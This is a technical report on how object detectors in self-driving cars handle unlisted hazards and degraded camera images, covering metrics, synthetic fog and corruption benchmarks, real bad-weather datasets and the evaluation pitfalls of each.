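# Detecting Objects Outside the Training Classes in Autonomous Driving When Camera Images Are Degraded

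## What a detector with a fixed class list can and cannot report

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" and a score between 0 and 1. Self-driving vehicles run detectors on their camera images many times a second. The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, uses those boxes along with other sensors and maps. Most detectors can assign only labels from a list of classes that the developers chose before training. Pascal VOC, a public photo collection that researchers have used for years, has 20 classes, and COCO, a larger collection, has 80.

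Roads contain objects outside a detector's fixed class list. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) collects examples of difficult driving situations, including lost cargo on the street and a bear in a residential area. It also covers problems with the image itself, such as heavy snow, a low sun, a leaf on the windscreen, and dead pixels after the camera has fallen.

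This report calls an object familiar if its class is on the training list and unlisted if it is not. The research literature also calls unlisted objects "unknown" or "out-of-distribution". An unlisted hazard is an unlisted object that the vehicle could hit or has to avoid. An image corruption is a change from weather, light, lens or sensor that alters the picture but not the objects in the scene.

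### One camera frame, step by step

The steps are easiest to follow in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), an older two-stage detector that researchers still test. A neural network first turns the frame into a coarse grid, typically of about 2,400 positions, each holding a list of numbers that summarises one patch of the image. At every position the detector places nine template boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, giving about 21,600 candidates. A small network gives each candidate an "objectness" score, an estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind, and adjusts the box's edges to fit better. The few hundred highest-scoring boxes go on to the second stage.

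The second stage scores each surviving candidate against every class on the list, plus an extra class called background. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that these scores have to add up to 1. A mattress therefore has to be classified as background or as something on the list. They also note that the detector does not compare a class score with the background score before reporting a box. A candidate that scores 0.55 for background and 0.40 for "car" is still reported as a car if the threshold for cars is 0.30.

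A detector reports only predictions that score above a confidence threshold. Detectors usually produce around a thousand predictions per image, according to Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) in *FindMeIfYouCan*, and developers usually set the threshold that gives the best accuracy on familiar test images, without taking unlisted objects into account. The last step, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box where several cover the same object. Newer designs can skip this step. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, train their detector to give one box per object from the start, though they say most detectors built on convolutional networks still remove duplicates afterwards.

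Other designs arrange the class scores differently. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, scores each class independently, so all the scores can be low at once, but nothing forces them to be low for an unfamiliar object such as a mattress. The early versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, give an objectness score and then class scores. None of these designs has an output that means "an object outside the training classes".

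### Why training can teach a detector to ignore things

Training compares the detector's candidate boxes with hand-drawn ones using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a hand-drawn box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels to the right, they share 4,000 pixels and cover 6,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.67. At 40 pixels to the right, it drops to 0.43.

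Ren and colleagues count a template box as an object if its IoU with some hand-drawn box is above 0.7, or is the highest that any template reaches for that box. They count it as "not an object" if its IoU is below 0.3 with every hand-drawn box. Suppose a mattress leans against a wall in a training photo, and nobody drew a box around it because mattresses were not on the class list. A template that fits the mattress perfectly has an IoU of zero with every hand-drawn box nearby, so training lowers its objectness score.

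*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) uses the term "hidden objects" for unlabelled objects that training treats as background, and *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (2025) criticises detectors for assuming that whatever is unlabelled is background. Training does not suppress all hidden objects equally. Ren and colleagues randomly sample only 256 templates per image at each training step, so many hidden objects are missed in any given step. In the second stage, the usual rule, as described in *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016), treats a candidate as background if its best IoU with a labelled object is between 0.1 and 0.5. A mattress well clear of every labelled object falls below 0.1, so under that rule only the first stage trains the detector to treat it as background.

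*Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) deleted 10% of the labels at random and tracked whether the detector still found the objects that had lost theirs. Right after training on an image, the detector found fewer of that image's unlabelled objects. The total number it found still rose over the first five passes through the data, because the detector kept learning from other labelled examples of the same classes. An unlisted class, such as mattresses, has no labelled examples, so training makes the detector less likely to find these objects without that later recovery.

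Training does not fully teach a detector to ignore unlabelled objects. In preliminary experiments for *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022), the first stage of a Faster R-CNN found unlabelled background objects with high confidence. Dhamija and colleagues report that YOLO's objectness score is also high for many unknown objects. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) notes that unlabelled objects are "explicitly learned as background", but that detectors still often report them as familiar classes. Many other hazards never appeared in the training images at all, so the detector has not learned either to report or to ignore them, and Dhamija and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect the detector to reject them.

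### What can happen to a mattress

A mattress has fallen off a roof rack and lies in the vehicle's lane. The detector can produce one of four results for it, and the planner can respond differently to each.

| Fate of the mattress | What the planner receives | What the planner could do |
|---|---|---|
| No box | Nothing | Drive on, unless radar, lidar or another sensor picks up the mattress |
| A box with a wrong familiar label | For example "car, 0.80" | Brake or steer round it, while predicting its movement as if it were a car |
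| A box below the threshold | Nothing, although the detector had a weak candidate | Drive on; or, if the system passes weak boxes along, slow down and wait for more frames |
| A box marked "unknown" | A position and a size, without a class | Treat it as a solid obstacle, slow down and keep clear |

A detector's final output looks the same whether it found no box for an object or found one that scored below the threshold, but the two failures need different fixes. Lowering the threshold can recover a low-scoring box, though it also produces more false alarms, and it does nothing where no candidate box exists. Telling the two failures apart requires logging the detector's output before the threshold is applied. To see roughly how often either one happens, consider a test by Montoya and colleagues, who ran a Faster R-CNN trained on the driving dataset BDD100K on two sets of photos that researchers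 use as a source of unknown objects. The detector returned nothing above the threshold in 59% of the images in one set and 45% in the other. These were everyday photos rather than road scenes, so the percentages do not carry over to a motorway, but empty output is clearly common.

A detector can give an unknown object a wrong label with a high score. Dhamija and colleagues show a Faster R-CNN, trained on Pascal VOC's 20 classes, that labelled an elephant "cow" with a score of 0.96. The wrong labels may follow a pattern. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) studied segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and found that unknown objects often took the label of a common class next to them or of a class that looked similar. A segmentation model may well label a mattress on the road as "road", which is about the most dangerous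 mistake it could make because the planner could treat the mattress as drivable surface. A box detector normally has no "road" class, so it is more likely to confuse the mattress with a similar-looking object. The label affects how the planner responds. "Car" at least makes the vehicle brake, while "pedestrian" may make it wait for the mattress to move, and "traffic sign" may not count as an obstacle at all.

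A detector with a fixed class list can produce every outcome in the table except a box marked "unknown". That requires what Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, call open-set detection, in which the detector can explicitly label an object outside its classes as unknown. However, *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023) notes that detectors that apply what they learned from known objects to unknown ones tend to mark many non-objects as unknown too. A planner that brakes hard for everything marked unknown will therefore brake for shadows, which is dangerous when there is traffic behind.

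### Counting hits and misses

The standard accuracy figures were made for familiar classes, and a small count shows what they do with a mattress. Take a test set with five real cars and one mattress. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object that no earlier box has claimed. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that it found. Here are its six "car" boxes, from the highest score down:

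| Score | What is in the box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | car | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | car | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.80 | mattress | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | car | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.55 | a shadow | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | car | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

The detector never produces a box for the fifth car. With a threshold of 0.50, it reports the first five rows, and its precision and recall are both 0.60.

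Average precision (AP) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where the precision at each recall level is the highest achieved at that level or any higher one. Here precision is 1.00 for the first two steps of recall, 0.75 for the third, 0.67 for the fourth, and 0 for the last, which the detector never reaches. Each step is 0.20 wide, so AP is 0.20 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) = 0.68. The mean AP over all classes is mAP. If AP is 0.68 for this class, 0.50 for pedestrians and 0.32 for cyclists, the detector's mAP is 0.50. Two mAP figures are comparable only if they use the same classes, images and IoU rule.

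If the detector draws no box on the mattress, AP for cars rises from 0.68 to 0.76. A detector that misses the mattress and lets the car drive straight at it therefore scores higher than one that mislabels it and makes the car brake. A detector that correctly marked the mattress "unknown" would also score 0.76. Dhamija and colleagues argue more generally that the usual tests overestimate real-world performance because they do not separate false alarms on unknown objects from false alarms on random background texture.

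The remedy is to count unlisted objects separately. Montoya and colleagues count an unlisted object as found only if a box marked "unknown" overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5. They divide the rest into objects that no box covers and objects covered by a box with a familiar label. *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (2022) makes the same distinction in an extended table of errors. An assessor should ask for both numbers, since a box with the wrong label still signals to the planner that something is there.

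### When the image changes as well

So far the mattress has lain in clear daylight. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, give formal definitions that separate a strange object from a strange image. They start from the training set and the distribution P of images x and labels y in it. A new sample is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, meaning that the training set holds practically nothing like it. Two types follow:

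- Semantic shift: P(y) ≈ 0, and P ≈ 0 for the part of the image that shows the object, while P > 0 for the image as a whole. The scene looks normal and something in it is new.
- Covariate shift: P(x) ≈ 0 while P(y) > 0. The whole image looks different and the objects in it are of the usual kinds.

Where P(x) ≈ 0 and P(y) ≈ 0 hold together, the two shifts combine.

These definitions are relative to one training set. Once it includes foggy images, fog is no longer a shift, as Schmidt and colleagues note, so an assessor cannot apply the definitions without knowing what the detector was trained on. The sign "≈ 0" is also imprecise. Hardly any new photograph matches a training photograph exactly, so one has to estimate how close is close enough, and the answer is a matter of degree (light fog was hard to tell from clear air in their experiments). The definitions also do not fully match a class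 list. Rubbish bins may appear unlabelled in thousands of training images, so their appearance is not new even though they are unlisted. A bizarre home-made trailer looks new even if "trailer" is on the list.

It is simpler to sort test cases by whether the object's class is on the list and whether the image is clear or degraded, because testers can check both directly.

| | Clear image | Degraded image |
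|---|---|---|
| Familiar object | A car at noon on a dry road. Ordinary test sets mostly measure this. | A car in fog. Covariate shift, if the training set had no such fog. |
| Unlisted object | A mattress at noon on a dry road. Semantic shift, if the training set had nothing like it. | A mattress in fog. Both shifts at once, on the same two conditions. |

Degraded images can cause a detector to mislabel even objects from its training classes. Dhamija and colleagues show examples in conditions such as snow or rain. Good results on cars in fog and on mattresses in clear daylight still don't measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar objects in degraded images, such as a mattress in fog.

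### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers often use the name "out-of-distribution detection" for methods that address three different questions: whether an image is unusual, whether a box is wrong, and whether the detector missed an object. An answer to one can be useless for another. If a mattress lies in the lane on a clear day and the detector puts no box on it, the image is normal and every box may be right, but the detector has missed the object that matters most. In thick fog, the image is unusual, but the detector can still box every car correctly and make no errors. If the detector calls a van a bus, the box is wrong even though every object in the image belongs to a listed class.

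Schmidt and colleagues give each frame a single score. They average the network's features over the whole image and check how close the result is to the training images. This suits fog, which affects the whole image, but a mattress 80 metres ahead fills a tiny part of the frame and will hardly change the average.

Judging individual boxes requires a score for each one. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) uses a second model, SAM3, to check whether the class the detector named is in the image, and treats the box as unknown if SAM3 cannot confirm it. On familiar test data, the method rejected 5.00% of the boxes. Real familiar objects that SAM3 failed to confirm made up 0.27 percentage points of that, and the detector's own mistakes, such as a wrong class or a box on nothing, made up the other 4.73. A rejection is therefore good evidence that a box is wrong, but much weaker evidence that an unlisted object is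 present.

Neither score can reveal a missed object, because a missed object has no box to score. Montoya and colleagues illustrate this with a photo in which the detector misses the camels and wrongly reports a "car". AUROC and FPR95, two standard measures of how well a method tells familiar boxes from unknown ones, count the car but not the camels. Counting misses requires test images in which every object is labelled, including objects outside any class list, and existing test sets fall short. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) found unlabelled traffic cones in COCO-Mixed, a test set made for this purpose, and its relabelled version has more than four times as many unknown objects. Under the old labels, a detector that correctly marked one of those cones as unknown would have been penalised for a false alarm.

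## Making the degraded test images

A tester who needs labelled images of a mattress in fog can add fog to clear photographs by computer or photograph a mattress on a foggy day. Adding fog by computer leaves every object where it was, so the boxes drawn on the clear image still fit. The tester can also run the detector on clear and foggy versions of the same scene and compare the results. Suppose a test set contains 200 hazards outside the training classes, and the detector finds 120 of them in the clear images and 90 in the foggy ones. Because the hazards are the same, the tester can list those found only in the clear images (35, say, with 5 others found only in the foggy ones) and check whether they were small, distant or grey.

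Real images rarely show the same scene in both clear and bad weather. The traffic differs, and usually the place does too. These differences can make detection look better in bad weather than in clear weather. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports higher detection scores on some bad-weather parts of ACDC, a real dataset described below, than on its clear part, probably because the clear images held more small objects. Real images are also scarce for some conditions, and someone has to draw new boxes around objects that are hard to see. However, they show weather as a camera records it, including the spray, reflections and dirt that a simulation may leave out.

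### The ImageNet-C corruptions

Many synthetic test sets follow the ImageNet-C scheme. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it for testing programs that classify whole photographs. The scheme applies 15 corruptions from four families, each at five severities, to make 75 degraded versions of every image. It also includes four more corruptions, one per family, for use during development.

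| Family | The 15 test corruptions | For development |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

The designers chose the severity settings for each corruption, so "fog, severity 3" does not correspond to any visibility in metres. Hendrycks and Dietterich save the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

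Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted the corruptions to images of any size and applied them to three detection datasets to create Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C, the last of which shows German street scenes. They applied every corruption to every image at every severity, which produced 375,000 test images from COCO's 5,000 validation images.

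*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller protocol that gives each image one corruption at one severity, rotating through the 75 combinations. The same 5,000 images then make 5,000 test images, or about 67 per combination. That is enough for an overall score but leaves little data for finer comparisons. If cyclists appear in one image in a hundred, a typical combination has either one image with a cyclist or none. The tester also cannot follow one object from severity 1 to severity 5, because each severity uses different images. Both protocols have produced datasets called "COCO-C", so an assessor needs to know which protocol was used to interpret a "COCO-C" score.

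Elastic transformation, one of the 15 corruptions, is a particular problem for detection because it stretches and shifts parts of the image but leaves the labelled boxes where they were. Becker and colleagues point out that some of the lost accuracy then comes from boxes that no longer fit. An assessor can leave this corruption out without losing anything relevant to driving.

### Corruptions that share a name

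Becker and colleagues compared three collections of corruption software on COCO images: 19 ImageNet-C-style corruptions, 24 distortions from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 simulated camera and system failures. They sorted each corruption by its visible effect and by its cause, which can be the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's image processing, or data transfer. The cause matters because a detector that handles blur from one source may fail on blur from another. An out-of-focus lens, a moving camera and excessive smoothing by software can all produce similar-looking blur, but they differ in where the blur falls in the image and in what makes it worse.

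They also measured how strongly each severity level degrades the images. One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), compares the degraded image with the original pixel by pixel. PSNR is given in decibels, and a lower value means more damage. In their tables, a value of 50 means no measurable change.

| Corruption and collection | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
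| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C style | 27.5 | 22.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur, image-quality research | 50.0 | 27.4 | 21.3 |
| Fog, ImageNet-C style | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Fog, camera and system failures | 13.0 | 10.1 | 10.7 |

At severity 1, one version of Gaussian blur visibly softens the image, while the other leaves it unchanged. The second version at severity 3 is about as strong as the first at severity 1. Five of the 24 image-quality distortions, including impulse noise, produced no measurable change at any severity, so any detector would look perfectly robust to them. In the ImageNet-C collection, saturation is weaker at severity 3 than at severity 2.

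PSNR alone can mislead. Between severities 3 and 5, the second kind of fog gets slightly weaker by PSNR, but LPIPS, which compares images through the features of a neural network, rises from 0.48 to 0.69, meaning more damage. Neither measures how hard the image is for a detector. Michaelis and colleagues found no simple relation between the change in pixel values and the loss of accuracy. Fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves local shapes intact, while impulse noise changes few pixels and greatly reduces accuracy. The measurements are still worth asking for because they reveal when raising the severity setting weakens the degradation or leaves it unchanged.

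### Deriving synthetic fog

For fog, a tester can replace the arbitrary scale with physics. In even fog, light from an object loses a fraction β of its remaining strength per metre on the way to the camera. After d metres, the share left is t = exp(−βd). Fog also scatters daylight towards the camera. Call the brightness of endlessly deep fog the airlight, A. A thin slice of fog at distance x, with thickness dx, adds βA dx of light, and a share exp(−βx) of that gets through to the camera. Adding up the slices from 0 to d gives A(1 − exp(−βd)), which is A(1 − t). The two parts together make the fog formula:

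observed pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × airlight, with t = exp(−βd)

Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, or 2.996/β. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km, so β in fog is at least about 0.003 per metre.

For a mattress 50 metres ahead, β = 0.005 gives t = exp(−0.25) = 0.78, and β = 0.02 gives t = exp(−1) = 0.37. The visibilities are about 600 m and 150 m. Other distances follow in the same way:

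| Share of light that gets through (t) | 25 m | 50 m | 100 m | 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.005, visibility 600 m | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.02, visibility 150 m | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| β = 0.06, visibility 50 m | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

Fog reduces the contrast available to the detector. Suppose the mattress has a brightness of 0.60 and the asphalt around it 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. The airlight adds the same amount to both, so the fog multiplies the difference between them by t. At 50 metres, the difference falls from 0.30 to 0.23 in the lighter fog and to 0.11 in the thicker one. At 150 metres in the thicker fog, it is 0.015, about four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image.

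*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) used this formula to make Foggy Cityscapes. Foggy Lost and Found applies the same idea to unlisted objects, in this case small hazards on the road. The formula needs the distance of every pixel, but the distances in Cityscapes are estimated from a pair of cameras and have many errors and holes. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore divided each image into about 2,000 patches of similar colour, fitted a flat surface to every patch with enough reliable distances, and gave each remaining patch the surface of a similar patch nearby. They made each scene at five fog densities, with visibility ranging from 600 m down to 50 m.

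The resulting images have known flaws. Most Cityscapes scenes are sunny, and sharp shadows look wrong in fog. Only 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled images had an overcast sky and a correct airlight estimate, and only 52 of those are in the validation set. An assessor should check whether a "Foggy Cityscapes" score comes from the selected images or from all of them. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) reports that wrong distances also leave visible artefacts. It avoids them by rendering whole scenes by computer, which makes the distances exact but the rest of the scene artificial too. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) presents a revised version of Foggy Cityscapes that uses the labelled outlines of objects to keep the edges between near and far ones sharp, which probably helps less with unlabelled objects such as a mattress.

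The formula assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that the airlight is constant across the image. The airlight assumption generally holds only during the day, because at night headlamps and street lights brighten some parts of the fog far more than others.

Inherited labels can also mark objects that no camera-based detector could find. At β = 0.06, a car 100 metres away keeps its box although only 0.2% of its light gets through, which is less than one brightness step. Testers need to decide before the test whether such objects count as misses, or report recall separately by distance. The car is still a danger, but the remedy is to drive slower or use another sensor.

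### Real bad-weather sets

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove around Switzerland and labelled 4,006 images: 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 at night. They matched GPS positions to pair each image with a clear daytime one taken from roughly the same spot. Labellers used the daytime image and neighbouring video frames to identify things that were unclear in the degraded image. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average.

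These pairs show the same street but different traffic, so they do not allow an object-by-object comparison. The camera sat behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and in clear weather, so the glass may cause some of the difference between clear and rainy images. Each recording has only one condition, so the set has no images of rain at night. Labels for the 2,000 test images are withheld, which leaves an outside assessor about 100 validation images per condition. ACDC began as a set for labelling pixels, and *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) had to derive boxes for traffic lights and signs from the pixel labels. The labels cover 19 classes and scoring ignores everything outside them, so ACDC scores do not show whether a detector can find other objects, such as a mattress.

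*DAWN* (2020) has 1,000 real traffic images with bounding boxes, divided among fog, snow, rain and sandstorms. It has no clear-weather images of the same scenes. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) count 1,027 images in the released version and note that it has no official training and test split. Two teams can therefore report DAWN results from different images.

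A fog chamber is a hall that technicians fill with real fog around a scene the tester controls. Ulm University's *Welcome to the DENSE datasets* describes the Seeing Through Fog dataset, which has 1,500 measurements from such a chamber and 12,000 samples recorded in various weather and light. A chamber is useful for testing hazards outside the training classes because the tester can put a real mattress on the floor and photograph it before and after the fog comes in.

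### DRIVE-C, a controlled set

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies synthetic corruptions to dashcam-style video instead of web photographs. It starts from 10 clear clips of 128 frames, about four seconds each, filmed in Michigan on two days in April 2026. Applying twelve corruptions at five severities produces 600 degraded clips, for a total of 78,080 frames including the originals. Every degraded frame lines up pixel by pixel with its original, and the files record the settings used to make it. Because the clips are continuous, a tester can also see whether a detector loses an object for one frame or for two seconds.

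DRIVE-C has no bounding boxes, so a tester would have to label the 1,280 clear frames and then copy the labels to the other 76,800. The frames come from ten short clips, which are too few to support much of a conclusion about roads in general. Severity runs from 0.08 to 0.75 on a scale with no physical unit. The set includes neither stereo images nor lidar, so its fog cannot be based on measured distances. Aher also applies the fog to the three night clips, where a constant airlight is doubtful. Each clip has a "sensor health" value that falls steadily as severity rises. Aher presents this as a check on the data, but the fall is expected because the value is calculated from the severity.

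### What goes wrong

The severity levels should come from the operational design domain (ODD), the range of roads, weather, light and speeds in which the vehicle may drive itself. Otherwise, a detector may do well at "severity 3" and still fail in weather the vehicle meets every winter. If the ODD permits driving down to 150 m of visibility, the fog test needs images at β = 0.02 and in at least one thicker fog, to show how sharply performance falls beyond the limit.

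ImageNet-C adds fog by laying a random cloud pattern over the image without regard to distance. A bumper at 5 metres can disappear while a truck at 100 metres stays clear. This makes nearby objects too hard to detect and distant ones too easy, though early detection matters most for distant hazards.

Simulated rain can leave out some of the effects of real rain, which puts streaks in the air, water on the road and drops on the lens or windscreen. The 15 ImageNet-C corruptions include none of these, though spatter, one of four extra corruptions for development, resembles the drops. DRIVE-C has rain streaks and lens drops, but in separate clips. Michaelis and colleagues found that real images labelled "rainy" in BDD100K often show wet roads but no falling rain. Testers can combine corruptions, but they have to report the order because blur followed by noise looks different from noise followed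 by blur.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to state it. Michaelis and colleagues reserve the 15 corruptions for the final test. Sakaridis and colleagues trained pixel-labelling models on one density of synthetic fog in Foggy Cityscapes and tested them on others. Accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the training density and dropped beyond it, so a test at the training density alone would not have revealed the drop. Assessors should therefore ask the developer for a full list of the image changes used in training, and test with some corruptions that are not on it.

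### Evidence that synthetic scores predict real ones

The evidence that results on synthetically degraded images carry over to real ones is indirect. Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the training images repainted in the style of random paintings, which pushes a detector to rely on shape more than texture. This raised a Faster R-CNN's average score on the corrupted Cityscapes images from 12.2 to 17.2. On real BDD100K images, the same method raised the score from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night. Scores rose in both tests, but the gains on real images were about a point or less. The datasets differ, so the sizes of the gains are not strictly comparable. Michaelis and colleagues also count Foggy Cityscapes as a test on natural distortions, although its fog is synthetic.

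Sakaridis and colleagues found that training a pixel-labelling model on 498 synthetic foggy images improved its score on 101 real foggy images from 34.9% to 37.8%, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions. Training on a cruder fog simulation, which filled holes in the distance data from the nearest known pixel, reached only 36.2%. These results suggest that synthetic fog is similar enough to real fog to be useful for training, and that more careful distance estimates help. They do not show that a detector would score similarly in synthetic and real fog.

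A direct test would run a dozen or more detectors on synthetic and real images of comparable scenes and check whether the detectors rank in the same order and lose similar amounts of accuracy on both. Michaelis and colleagues compared three training recipes for one detector, which is too few to establish a ranking. Until someone runs such a test for the detectors and weather in question, synthetic images are best for finding weaknesses and comparing two versions of one detector. Estimating how many hazards a vehicle will miss in real fog requires images taken in fog.

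## Measuring familiar classes in degraded images

The simplest use of degraded test images is to check how well a detector still finds familiar objects, such as cars and pedestrians. The labels for these objects already exist, and a detector that misses cars in fog is unlikely to do better with objects outside its training classes, such as a mattress on the road.

Michaelis and colleagues summarise such a test with two numbers. The mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the detector's average score over every corruption c and severity s:

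mPC = sum of P(c, s) over all corruptions and severities ÷ (number of corruptions × number of severities)

P is the usual accuracy score, such as mAP. With 15 corruptions at five severities, mPC is the average of 75 scores. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is mPC divided by the score on clean images. A detector that scores 40 on clean images and averages 20 on corrupted ones has an rPC of 50%.

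A detector can have a higher rPC than another and still score lower on both clean and corrupted images. Michaelis and colleagues trained one Faster R-CNN on ordinary COCO photographs and another on the same photographs repainted in the style of random paintings. The first scored 36.3 on clean images and 18.2 on corrupted ones, an rPC of 50%. The second scored 21.5 and 14.1, an rPC of 66%. Its rPC was higher because its clean score was so much lower.

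The same thing happens with people in real fog. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, tested detectors on foggy images containing 238 people. The small YOLOv8n had a recall of 45% for people in clear images and 40% in fog, so it kept 89% of its recall. The larger YOLO11m fell from 55% to 45% and kept 82%, but it still found more people in the fog, 108 compared with 94 for YOLOv8n. An assessor should therefore use rPC only alongside the clean score and mPC, which Michaelis and colleagues use for ranking.

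mPC has a weakness of its own, because it gives every corruption equal weight. Suppose detector A scores 20 under all 15 corruptions, while detector B scores 24 under 14 of them and 0 in fog. B has the higher mPC, 22.4 against 20, although it is blind in fog. An assessor needs the separate score for each corruption that can occur in the operational design domain.

### The 2019 results

Michaelis and colleagues ran the first of these tests on the three corrupted datasets described in the previous section. The results below are for a Faster R-CNN with a standard backbone, the part of the network that turns the image into features.

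| Dataset | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

Scores run from 0 to 100. The Pascal VOC score accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, while the other two scores average over increasingly strict IoU thresholds up to 0.95, so the Pascal VOC values in the first two columns cannot be compared with those in the other two rows. The largest fall was on Cityscapes, the only driving dataset of the three, and Michaelis and colleagues note that it contains many small objects.

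A stronger backbone helped on both clean and corrupted images. Replacing the standard backbone with the largest one tested raised the COCO score from 36.3 to 41.3 and mPC from 18.2 to 23.4, about five points each. Improving the later stages, which turn features into boxes, helped less. Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes repeatedly, gained 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones. They think this is because the later stages cannot recover information the backbone has already lost.

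These detectors all date from 2019 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current vehicle can do.

### Newer detectors

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tests 61 detectors, nearly all trained on COCO, the newest from January 2024. Some are text-prompted detectors, which a later section covers. The benchmark applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and a set of "3D" corruptions, all at severity 3. The 3D corruptions use estimated distances to make fog thicken and focus blur vary with depth. (The paper counts ten 3D corruptions in one place and names eight in another.)

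The main score is the detector's lowest mAP under any corruption, not its average. Detector B in the example above would score 0. Every detector scored near zero on this measure. Scores under most corruptions were reasonable, though well below the clean scores. However, the detectors failed almost completely under the 3D corruptions for fog and two kinds of motion blur. Fog and motion blur both matter for driving. The near-zero scores are a useful warning, but they barely separate the detectors, so an assessor choosing between two still needs their scores for each corruption.

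Detectors with higher clean scores generally had higher worst-case scores too. The backbone again made a large difference, while size mattered only moderately. Backbones built on transformers, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other, were more robust than most convolutional ones, though the modern convolutional ConvNeXt-B came close. Some recent detectors, including DINO and Co-DETR, did poorly on corrupted images when paired with the older ResNet-50 backbone. It is therefore hard to judge a detector's robustness without knowing its backbone.

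The paper also compares synthetic corruptions with real weather, but only for segmentation models. Models with a higher average score on the 15 corruptions also scored higher on the real bad-weather images of ACDC. The correlation was strong for the average score and for synthetic snow, but weak for synthetic fog and brightness. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion for detectors, which it left out, and the weak correlation for fog is a reason for caution even with segmentation models.

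### From clear days in BDD100K to bad weather in ACDC

Mahin and colleagues used only images taken in real weather. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, validated them on another 1,757, and measured a baseline on 3,563 further clear images. They then tested the detectors on ACDC without further training, using 490 images in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. The test covers the car, bus, truck and person classes.

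The table gives the percentage drop in mAP from the clear baseline. A box counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, and if a score rises, the drop counts as zero. The robustness index is the average mAP over the four ACDC conditions divided by the clear mAP, so it works like rPC and has the same weakness.

| Detector | Clear mAP | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
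| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% | 0.726 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% | 0.748 |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% | 0.747 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% | 0.804 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% | 0.686 |

Every detector performed worst at night, and fog appeared almost harmless. Faster R-CNN had the highest index, but its average mAP on ACDC was 0.450, lower than YOLO11m's 0.509.

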